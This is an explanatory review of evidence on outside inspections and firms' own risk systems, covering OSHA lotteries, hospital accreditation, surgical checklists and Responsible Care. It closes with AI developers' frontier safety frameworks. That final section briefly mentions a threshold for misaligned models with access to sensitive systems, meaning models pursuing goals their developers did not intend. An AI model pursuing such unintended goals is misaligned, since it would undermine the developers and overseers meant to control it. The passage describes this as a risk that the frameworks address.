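Assigning the new practice at random avoids the bias that arises when participants volunteer for it. In a large enough sample, it also balances other changes that happen at the same time between the groups. Disasters can still be too rare to reveal an effect, and people can still misreport incidents.

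### The arithmetic of rare disasters

Suppose that firms without some practice have a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and that the practice halves this to 0.5%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (this is called 80% power). With p₁ and p₂ as the two yearly rates, the number of firm-years they need in each group is about

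n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates the formula gives 7.84 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 firm-years in each group. The researchers would then expect about 47 disasters in one group and 23 in the other.

That would take less than five years with 1,000 firms in each group, but over 1,500 years with three. Only a handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, so counting disasters will not reveal whether those companies' safety practices work.

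The requirement depends heavily on how common the harm is and how much the practice reduces it:

| Yearly rate without the practice | Yearly rate with it | Firm-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they are correct only if disasters at different firms are independent. If all the firms buy the same faulty valve or hold the same mortgage bonds, the data contain less information than the number of firm-years suggests.

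### What to measure instead

Researchers can count near misses, which happen much more often than disasters. But somebody has to notice a near miss and choose to report it, so a falling count may mean that the plant is safer or that staff are reporting less. Some near misses are also invisible. If an operator at Geismar had turned on the hot water while the closed-off standby reboiler was empty, nothing would have happened, so there would have been nothing to report. A company can also prevent many minor injuries without addressing whatever might cause an explosion.

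The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* also argues that when OSHA chooses inspection sites by injury rate alone, it visits many firms that comply fully with the rules. The agency also misses firms that report inaccurately, or whose dangerous conditions have not yet caused serious harm.

Another option is an independent test, such as running flawed batteries through a scanner or staging an unannounced oil spill drill. This gives an answer in a day, but only about the fault or emergency the tester thought of. Staff may also behave better on the day than usual.

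The best protection against false reports is to have a second team repeat the measurement where possible, as in the Gujarat auditor experiment. This confirms only that the reading is right, so separate evidence is still needed that keeping readings below the limit prevents harm.

All these substitutes are more useful when researchers have compared them with actual harm somewhere. Ordinary injuries and hospital deaths are common enough to count directly, which is why much of the good evidence on outside checks comes from workplaces and hospitals.

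### Workplace inspections in the United States

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. They counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's incentive to record those claims.

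Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected firms, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, and 4.4% of inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of uninspected firms.

Levine's description of this kind of design as the "gold standard" is a little generous. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the lottery and lost, so they built the comparison group afterwards by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a firm the lottery had picked. For these reasons, a US Department of Labor review published under the study's title rated the causal evidence only "moderate". Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections,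 so a large bias seems unlikely.

OSHA used a lottery for some federal inspections. Every year it listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and each local office said how many it could visit. Software then picked that many workplaces at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the lists from 2001 to 2010.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, describes a trial of 13,251 workplaces. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, workplaces picked by lottery for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. That just misses the usual 5% threshold,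 but the researchers had committed to this analysis in advance, so they could not have chosen it for its result.

The published version gives a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries (9%) per inspection over five years. Part of the difference arises because inspections did not always follow the lottery. Johnson and colleagues show in an appendix that, four years after the lottery, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces it picked and 28% of those it passed over. The 3% figure compares these two groups whether or not the workplaces in them were inspected, so it understates the effect of one inspection. The 9% figure is an estimate of that effect, but it probably depends more than the 3% figure on how the researchers allowed for the late inspections.

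Employers reported these injuries themselves. Johnson and colleagues focused on serious injuries partly because employers are less likely to leave them out. OSHA also audits a random sample of the reports and has found little misreporting.

An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Even if each one prevented only 0.8 injuries, as the more cautious calculation suggests, that is about $4,250 per injury prevented. This excludes what employers spent on fixing the problems inspectors found.

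A smaller federal trial could not establish whether inspections reduce injuries. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, randomly assigned 2,520 workplaces to a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. They also compared workplaces on either side of the injury-rate cutoffs for OSHA's lists. Neither method found a statistically significant effect, and together they could rule out only a reduction in the injury rate of more than 40%. Earlier research suggested a reduction of 3% to 4%, which this evaluation had almost no chance of detecting. Peto and colleagues say they could neither confirm nor refute that effect.

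Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, made the same comparison around OSHA's cutoff with many more years of data. A workplace just above the cutoff was about 23 percentage points more likely to get one of these inspections than one just below. They estimate that an inspection led to 1.8 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers the following year, a fall of about 20%, counting only injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. When they used only the one year of data that Peto and colleagues had used for this comparison, the effect was again small and not statistically significant.

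The 20% estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff and is much larger than the estimate from the lottery. Together, the studies suggest that an inspection prevents a few per cent to about 10% of injuries at dangerous workplaces, perhaps more in the first year.

### Extra pollution inspections in Gujarat

More inspections don't always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another trial that the researchers behind the auditor experiment ran with an Indian environmental regulator. They doubled the inspection rate for a random set of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random too.

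Counting only inspections and citations would have made the trial look more successful than it was. An earlier version of the paper, by Duflo and colleagues, reports that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, meaning plants with emissions about five times the standard or worse, and compliance rose only slightly.

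Duflo and colleagues' preferred explanation is poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The extra visits mostly went to plants that broke the rules by modest amounts, which the regulator seldom punished severely. In the 2014 version, the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as it did elsewhere.

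Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspecting plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as inspecting the same number of plants at random would have. That figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on their model of how plants and the regulator behave. They found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better measurements would have improved its judgement about which plants to inspect.

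This contradicts the American results less than it seems to. OSHA randomly chose workplaces from a list of those with several times the average injury rate, so even its random inspections were of dangerous workplaces.

### Unannounced visits to hospitals

American hospitals need either accreditation or a satisfactory review by a state agency to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. About three-quarters pay a private body to accredit them. The largest of these bodies, the Joint Commission, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months to watch how staff work, from hand-washing to keeping clinical notes. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. The Joint Commission used to announce its visits, and an older government report, *Hospital Quality*, described those visits as collegial and so tightly scheduled that they left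 little room to follow up leads.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, examined whether fewer patients die while accreditation inspectors are visiting. They used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. For each hospital, they compared patients admitted in the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Hospitals can't choose the week, and the two groups were similar.

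Of the 244,787 patients admitted during visits, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 290 fewer deaths, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 540. The researchers also shuffled the visit dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes this produced. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted drop was 0.38 percentage points.

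The things inspectors look for did not seem to explain it. Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article about the study, reports no change in infections picked up in hospital, which better hand-washing should reduce. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more careful because someone was watching. They had half expected the opposite, since a visit is a large distraction. Senior staff may also have spent more time on the wards that week, but the study didn't identify what people did differently.

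Deaths returned to their earlier level once the visit was over. Accreditation could still reduce deaths all year, because hospitals might be more careful if inspectors could come in any week. A comparison between neighbouring weeks couldn't detect this effect, since deaths would be lower in all of them.

### Accredited hospitals and the others

Finding such a lasting effect requires comparing different hospitals. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,400 hospitals using 4.2 million Medicare admissions. Private bodies had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies inspected the other 1,063.

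| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, but their data do not support so strong a conclusion. The difference in deaths among medical patients had a p-value of 0.03, which missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that they had set because they were making four comparisons. However, the difference was 0.4 percentage points, more than three times the effect of having inspectors in the building, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.8. The data are about as consistent with a worthwhile benefit as with a very small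 one.

The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini (2019) objected that the study compared radically different hospitals. Of the state-inspected ones, 93% had fewer than 100 beds, while 66% of those accredited by the Joint Commission had more than 100. Lam and colleagues had adjusted for size, teaching status and location, and 1,216 of the accredited hospitals were also small. The study could therefore have compared small hospitals only with each other, which would have answered much of the objection. But small hospitals that choose to pay for accreditation may still differ from those that don't. Lam and colleagues thought such differences would favour the accredited hospitals, because they probably have more money, whereas Pellegrini thought the study was biased against them.

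A bigger limitation is that every hospital in the study had some outside check. State inspectors also arrive unannounced, and hospitals can expect them every year. PSNet, a patient safety website, suggests in its note on Lam and colleagues that the two kinds of review may have become similar in method and effectiveness. A hospital can therefore use the study to judge whether private accreditation is worth the extra cost, but the study cannot show whether patients would be as safe without any inspection.

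Research from other countries is mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. But several of the favourable studies compared hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them badly. A well-run hospital is likely to meet the standards better and have a lower death rate, even if the standards themselves don't prevent any deaths.

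In South Korea, deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals gained accreditation, according to *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*. That study compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, so better treatment everywhere could explain the fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a stronger design, a time series with a comparison group, and found no significant improvement overall. Deaths may have risen, perhaps because accredited hospitals began to receive sicker patients.

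Newer work hasn't settled what accreditation achieves. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared the Joint Commission with a rival accreditor across 1,043 large American hospitals on 24 measures. All the hospitals were accredited, so the comparison can't show the effect of accreditation itself. Chance alone would also be expected to produce about one statistically significant difference in 24 tests at the usual 5% level.

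### After the inspector leaves

The benefit of a hospital visit disappeared within weeks. Li and Singleton found fewer injuries only in the first year after a workplace inspection, while in California the improvement lasted at least five years. The effect may last longer in workplaces because a machine guard that an inspector requires stays in place afterwards, whereas hospital staff may take extra care only during the visit. None of these studies tested that explanation, and it doesn't explain why the two workplace studies had different results.

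In the checks that reduced harm, inspectors went to places where people were getting hurt or dying, watched the work and could act on what they found. OSHA's inspectors walk through the site, discuss any violations with managers and usually follow up with a fine, which OSHA often reduces if the employer fixes the problem at once. The extra visits in Gujarat also involved looking at the plants, but few led to serious consequences. That suggests looking at a site isn't enough, although no study has varied these features one at a time.

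The trials may also underestimate what inspection achieves, because they compare firms that were inspected with firms that knew they could be. Levine says that the California study didn't measure the effect of this threat of inspection. If the threat makes every firm a little safer, an estimate based on the 9.4% would understate the damage from abolishing inspections.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted that a visit would prevent the most injuries. Sending them where the model predicted the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The researchers could estimate this only because OSHA had chosen some sites by lottery, so a regulator that adopts such a model would need to keep choosing some sites at random to find out whether the model works.

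## What studies of firms' own risk systems find

Inspectors visit workplaces only occasionally, and between visits safety depends on what the organisation itself does. Researchers have studied checklists, safety certificates, industry codes, compulsory plans and risk officers. Regulators sometimes choose whom to inspect by lottery, but none of the researchers below could assign these practices at random. Their results therefore depend on how well they accounted for other differences between organisations that adopted a practice and those that did not.

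### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They check, for example, that they have the right patient, that they gave any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that no sponge is missing. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after it, in eight hospitals from Seattle to rural Tanzania.

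Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. At one of the poorer hospitals, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mainly because far fewer wounds became infected. Staff there gave antibiotics at the right time to 30% of patients before the checklist and 96% with it, which may partly explain the improvement. Excluding this hospital, the overall complication rate still fell from about 10% to 7%.

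At another hospital, in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% after the checklist was introduced, although staff completed all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked for 94% of patients both before and after. The checklist may have helped in some other way, since it also required team members to introduce themselves and talk through the operation. Or staff may have been more careful because they knew that researchers were counting complications (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement didn't depend on whether a data collector was in the room, but staff could have known about the study without seeing one.

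### Compulsory checklists in Ontario

In July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations at 101 hospitals before each introduced its checklist with three months afterwards. Most of the hospitals used a Canadian version of the checklist.

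| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Patients who went home the same day | About 10% | 61% |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

The change in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant, but a real fall of 0.06 percentage points would still mean about 64 fewer deaths in those three months. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out a halving of the odds, at least for the checklists as Ontario's hospitals used them.

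One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients with a complete checklist, but not among the others. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to leave the checklist incomplete.

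Urbach and colleagues also suggest that checklists have less effect than the early studies implied. In their data, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If thousands of hospitals introduce a checklist, some will improve by luck, and those are the ones likely to publish an article.

The patients also differed, as many of Ontario's had minor procedures, such as eye surgery, from which few people die. But the death rate didn't fall significantly among emergency patients either (4.51% before and 4.12% after), so the mix of patients can't fully explain the different results. The death rate at the richer hospitals in the earlier study fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant on its own.

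The studies also differed in how hospitals introduced the checklist. In the eight-hospital study, a local researcher led the work at each hospital, and the study's organisers told that researcher where the hospital was falling short before asking them to introduce the checklist. Nearly all of Ontario's hospitals ran some kind of training, but the province didn't require teams to train together, which other studies that found large benefits had usually included. Writing for Longwoods, a health policy publisher, people who had helped to introduce checklists across Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods and worried that the study would harm patients.

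Ontario's compliance figures can't show whether teams used the checklist properly, just as the forklift drivers' training file couldn't show whether anyone had attended. Somebody would have to watch a sample of operations to find out. If teams were using the list properly and patients still did no better, the problem would be the list itself. The Dutch figure makes it likely that poor use of the list explains some of the missing benefit, but these numbers don't show that it explains all of it.

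### Safety certificates

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It required certain procedures but set no limit on injuries. It later became the basis of ISO 45001, now one of the most widely used management standards.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official American injury data. The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, a company that sells certification. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%.

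To get the second figure, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes over time. For example, if injuries fell from 10 to 7 a year at the certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at the uncertified ones, the researchers would attribute two of the three avoided injuries to certification.

On these findings, a customer who chooses a certified supplier can gain more than a regulator who makes certification compulsory. Suppose an average workplace has 10 injuries a year, and one about to seek certification has 8. If certification cuts injuries by 20%, the second workplace falls to 6.4, which is 36% below the average. The customer gets that whole difference. The regulator could hope for only the 20% reduction, and perhaps less, because many of the workplaces forced to certify would be reluctant.

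Matching can't account for other changes made at the same time as certification. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and replace old machines in the same year. The result also may not hold everywhere. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only weakly related to lower accident rates, and it was more common in industries with bad accident records.

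### Responsible Care and pollution

American chemical companies created a shared safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. The Bhopal accident had damaged the whole industry's reputation, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no standard for how much a firm had to achieve. A firm could meet the pollution code's requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste, for instance, by using less paper in its offices.

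That example comes from King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox note that firms assessed their own progress each year and that the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their own emissions. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and product, and measured how far above or below that estimate each plant was.

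Firms that polluted more than was typical for their type of business were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, although the industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. The difference in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that comparison relies on firms that joined or left, and few did. They therefore say it would be unwise to conclude that the programme made members worse, but they found no sign that it made them better.

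Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from differences in the kind of firm that joins. A firm enrols all its plants at once. If local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining then costs the company less, so it is more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, although nothing had changed there. Pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana should therefore reflect the effect of membership itself.

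In the published version, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so this would offset almost four years of that decline. An earlier draft, with a somewhat different sample and measure, found no effect in most of its tests and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. The size of the harm is therefore much less certain than the absence of a benefit. The method would also give wrong results if companies moved their dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, because New Jersey's rules would then raise pollution in Louisiana.

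### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Membership reduced these accidents by an estimated 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%.

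This estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. In the raw data, given in the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, member plants had more accidents than the others, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The model implies that without the programme members would have had 4.31, almost four times the rate of the others. Members did tend to be larger and to work in dirtier parts of the industry, but that is a big gap for those differences to explain. The result is also statistically significant only at the 10% level.

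A simpler method, matching member plants with similar non-members, estimates 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. That is roughly 30% fewer than members would otherwise have had, which seems more believable. However, matching can't correct for differences missing from the data.

The programme may have reduced accidents without reducing pollution, by helping firms do what was already in their interest. An explosion destroys the company's own property and raises its insurance costs, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign the yearly reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. But cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the federal database were not regulated, so a firm gained little by emitting less of them.

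The chemical industry's programme also seems to have protected firms' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less damage to the others after the programme was set up. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this benefit whether or not the plants became safer.

Critics often blamed the code's weakness on a lack of outside checks. In a student newspaper article about the research, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 members had to obtain third-party certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, used data on 1,136 plants to compare members with non-members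 before and after that change, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects outside certification to fix a weak code.

### When self-policing firms follow through

Some firms promise a regulator that they will look for their own violations and report them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which of these firms later improved, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act.

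Firms were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings fit together fairly well, because a firm that signs up to escape a threat may get what it wanted as soon as it signs, whereas close inspection continues afterwards. Under inspection, a firm that neglects its promise risks getting caught, and one that keeps it knows that its competitors can't easily cheat.

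Firms with a bad compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, in strategy+business, describes a similar result from the pair's earlier work, in which self-policing helped firms that already had good records. This is a problem for a programme like Responsible Care, which attracted firms that polluted more than others in their industry. If self-regulation works best at firms with good records, a regulator can use it to save inspection time there but shouldn't expect it to reform firms with bad ones.

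Regulators don't choose which firms to inspect at random, so heavily inspected firms may differ in other ways. For example, they may be bigger and have more staff to do the promised work. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### Compulsory planning

Several American states, including Massachusetts, required plants to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Any effect from these laws would be evidence that paper plans are not always useless.

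Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in the 14 states that adopted such regulations with plants in other states. Plants covered by the regulations reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another analysis of state programmes, also found strong evidence that they can affect pollution.

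Comparing states controls for national changes, such as a 1990 federal law on preventing pollution. Unlike Responsible Care, a state law also covers firms that would not have volunteered. But states that pass planning laws may also have stricter inspectors or more active campaigners, which could have reduced pollution even without the plans.

The emissions data can overstate reductions because a plant that uses a listed chemical must report it only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases 3,000. If it cuts both by 5%, it will use 9,880 pounds and no longer have to report. A researcher who treats the missing report as zero will record a reduction of 3,000 pounds, when the real reduction was 150. This could make planning laws that encourage many small cuts look more effective than they are.

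Even so, these results are evidence that compulsory planning can do more than produce paperwork. A plan for using less solvent is much easier to test than a plan for a huge oil spill, because the plant uses the solvent every day. Managers who study where the solvent goes may also find ways to save money.

### Chief risk officers

Before the financial crisis, many American banks responded to new laws by appointing a chief risk officer, a senior executive in charge of managing the bank's risks. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined whether this made banks more cautious. It studied the derivatives of the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays.

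Banks with a chief risk officer used more of the riskiest types of derivatives, including credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps, but not more of the older, safer types such as futures. At JP Morgan, the value of the assets underlying its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. The whole market for these contracts was booming, so one bank's growth is weak evidence by itself.

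Pernell and colleagues propose two mechanisms, the first of which is a change in what risk officers wanted. In the calm 1990s banks saw less need for people who warned of disaster, so risk officers began to present themselves as able to raise profits. They aimed for the highest return for a given amount of risk. Suppose one trade earns $6 million with a measured risk of $50 million, and another earns $15 million with a measured risk of $100 million. An officer who wants to keep risk low prefers the first, but one who wants the most return for the risk prefers the second, because it earns 15% of its measured risk instead of 12%. According to Newswise, risk officers also came to see the cushion between a bank's actual risk and the permitted limit as a waste of shareholders' money.

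The second mechanism is that managers of trading desks may have felt less need to police themselves once a senior executive was responsible for risk. Dobbin and his co-authors call this "organizational licensing". Diversity programmes similarly reassured participants in the experiments by Cheryl Kaiser and co-authors.

The study can't fully rule out that causation ran the other way. A bank planning to move into complicated new derivatives had good reason to hire someone who understood them. That would also explain why the use of futures didn't rise.

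### Why stronger risk departments went with smaller losses

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about large American banks in the same years. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index took into account whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

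Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and performed better. They also had lower tail risk, meaning that their shares lost less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. The main weakness of this evidence is that a cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad loans, without the first causing the second.

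Both studies could be right, partly because they measured different things. Pernell and colleagues counted derivatives, which a bank can use to protect itself as well as to gamble. Ellul and Yerramilli measured losses and the risk of losses, which are closer to the harm that risk management is meant to prevent. A bank could have held more credit derivatives than its rivals and still lost less in the crisis, if somebody with authority had limited how much it could lose on them.

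Pernell told the University of Toronto that banks had given their chief risk officers "a lot more power", and that this was part of the problem. So the idea that Pernell and colleagues studied officers who had only a title, while Ellul and Yerramilli studied officers with power, doesn't fully explain the different findings. The studies are easier to reconcile if power makes a risk officer more effective at whatever they are trying to do. The bankers Mikes interviewed had different aims, since some thought their job was to calculate risk and others thought it was to question it. Pernell also points out that many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers and had much less trouble with derivatives, and doesn't know why.

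Both studies cover large American banks from 1995 to 2010, so a researcher could combine them to check whether the banks whose derivatives grew after they appointed a risk officer also lost more in 2008. If they did, Pernell's account would look much stronger. If they lost no more than other banks, the extra derivatives may not have mattered much.

### The evidence by practice

The table lists a design as moderate if the researchers compared changes at similar organisations or dealt in some other way with the differences between adopters and non-adopters. It lists simple before-and-after comparisons and adjusted correlations as weak. None of the designs is as strong as random assignment.

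| Practice | Outcome measured | Direction of effect | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist, eight pilot hospitals | Deaths and complications | Large fall in both | Weak: before and after, no comparison group |
| Surgical checklist, compulsory in Ontario | Deaths and complications | No significant change | Weak, but large and covering most hospitals |
| OHSAS 18001 certificate | Injuries and illnesses | Fall of about 20% | Moderate: matched workplaces over time |
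| Responsible Care | Toxic emissions | No benefit, possibly a rise | Moderate: size of the rise uncertain |
| Responsible Care | Serious accidents | Fall, of very uncertain size | Moderate: depends heavily on the model |
| Third-party certification of Responsible Care | Accidents | No significant change | Moderate: members and non-members over time |
| Compulsory planning | Toxic releases | Fall | Moderate: states with and without the laws |
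| Promise to self-police | Compliance with air pollution law | Better under close inspection, worse at firms with bad records | Weak: firms and inspectors both made choices |
| Chief risk officer | Use of risky derivatives | Rise | Weak: the bank's plans may explain both |
| Strong, independent risk department | Bad loans and worst-day share losses | Fall | Weak to moderate: cautious banks may choose both |

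## What AI developers' risk frameworks contain and how they have been used

Like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, AI developers have written their own safety codes and mostly judge for themselves whether they follow them. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its frontier safety framework is its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

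### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks name a few risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. For each risk, the developer sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the danger became serious. Staff then test new models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer should add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection for the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filters. Somebody then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

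This resembles a rule that a plant must fit a relief valve before it runs a vessel above a certain pressure. An engineer can read the pressure off a gauge, but no instrument measures a model's ability to help make a weapon. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in explaining why it rewrote its framework in February. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

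### From test result to release at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another concerns models that have access to sensitive systems and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The last concerns models that automate research, especially AI research, because they could speed up progress so much that the other dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

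Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress.

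Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report that assesses each danger and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being dangerous anyway. So the chief executive, who has the most obvious commercial reason to release the model, normally shares the final decision.

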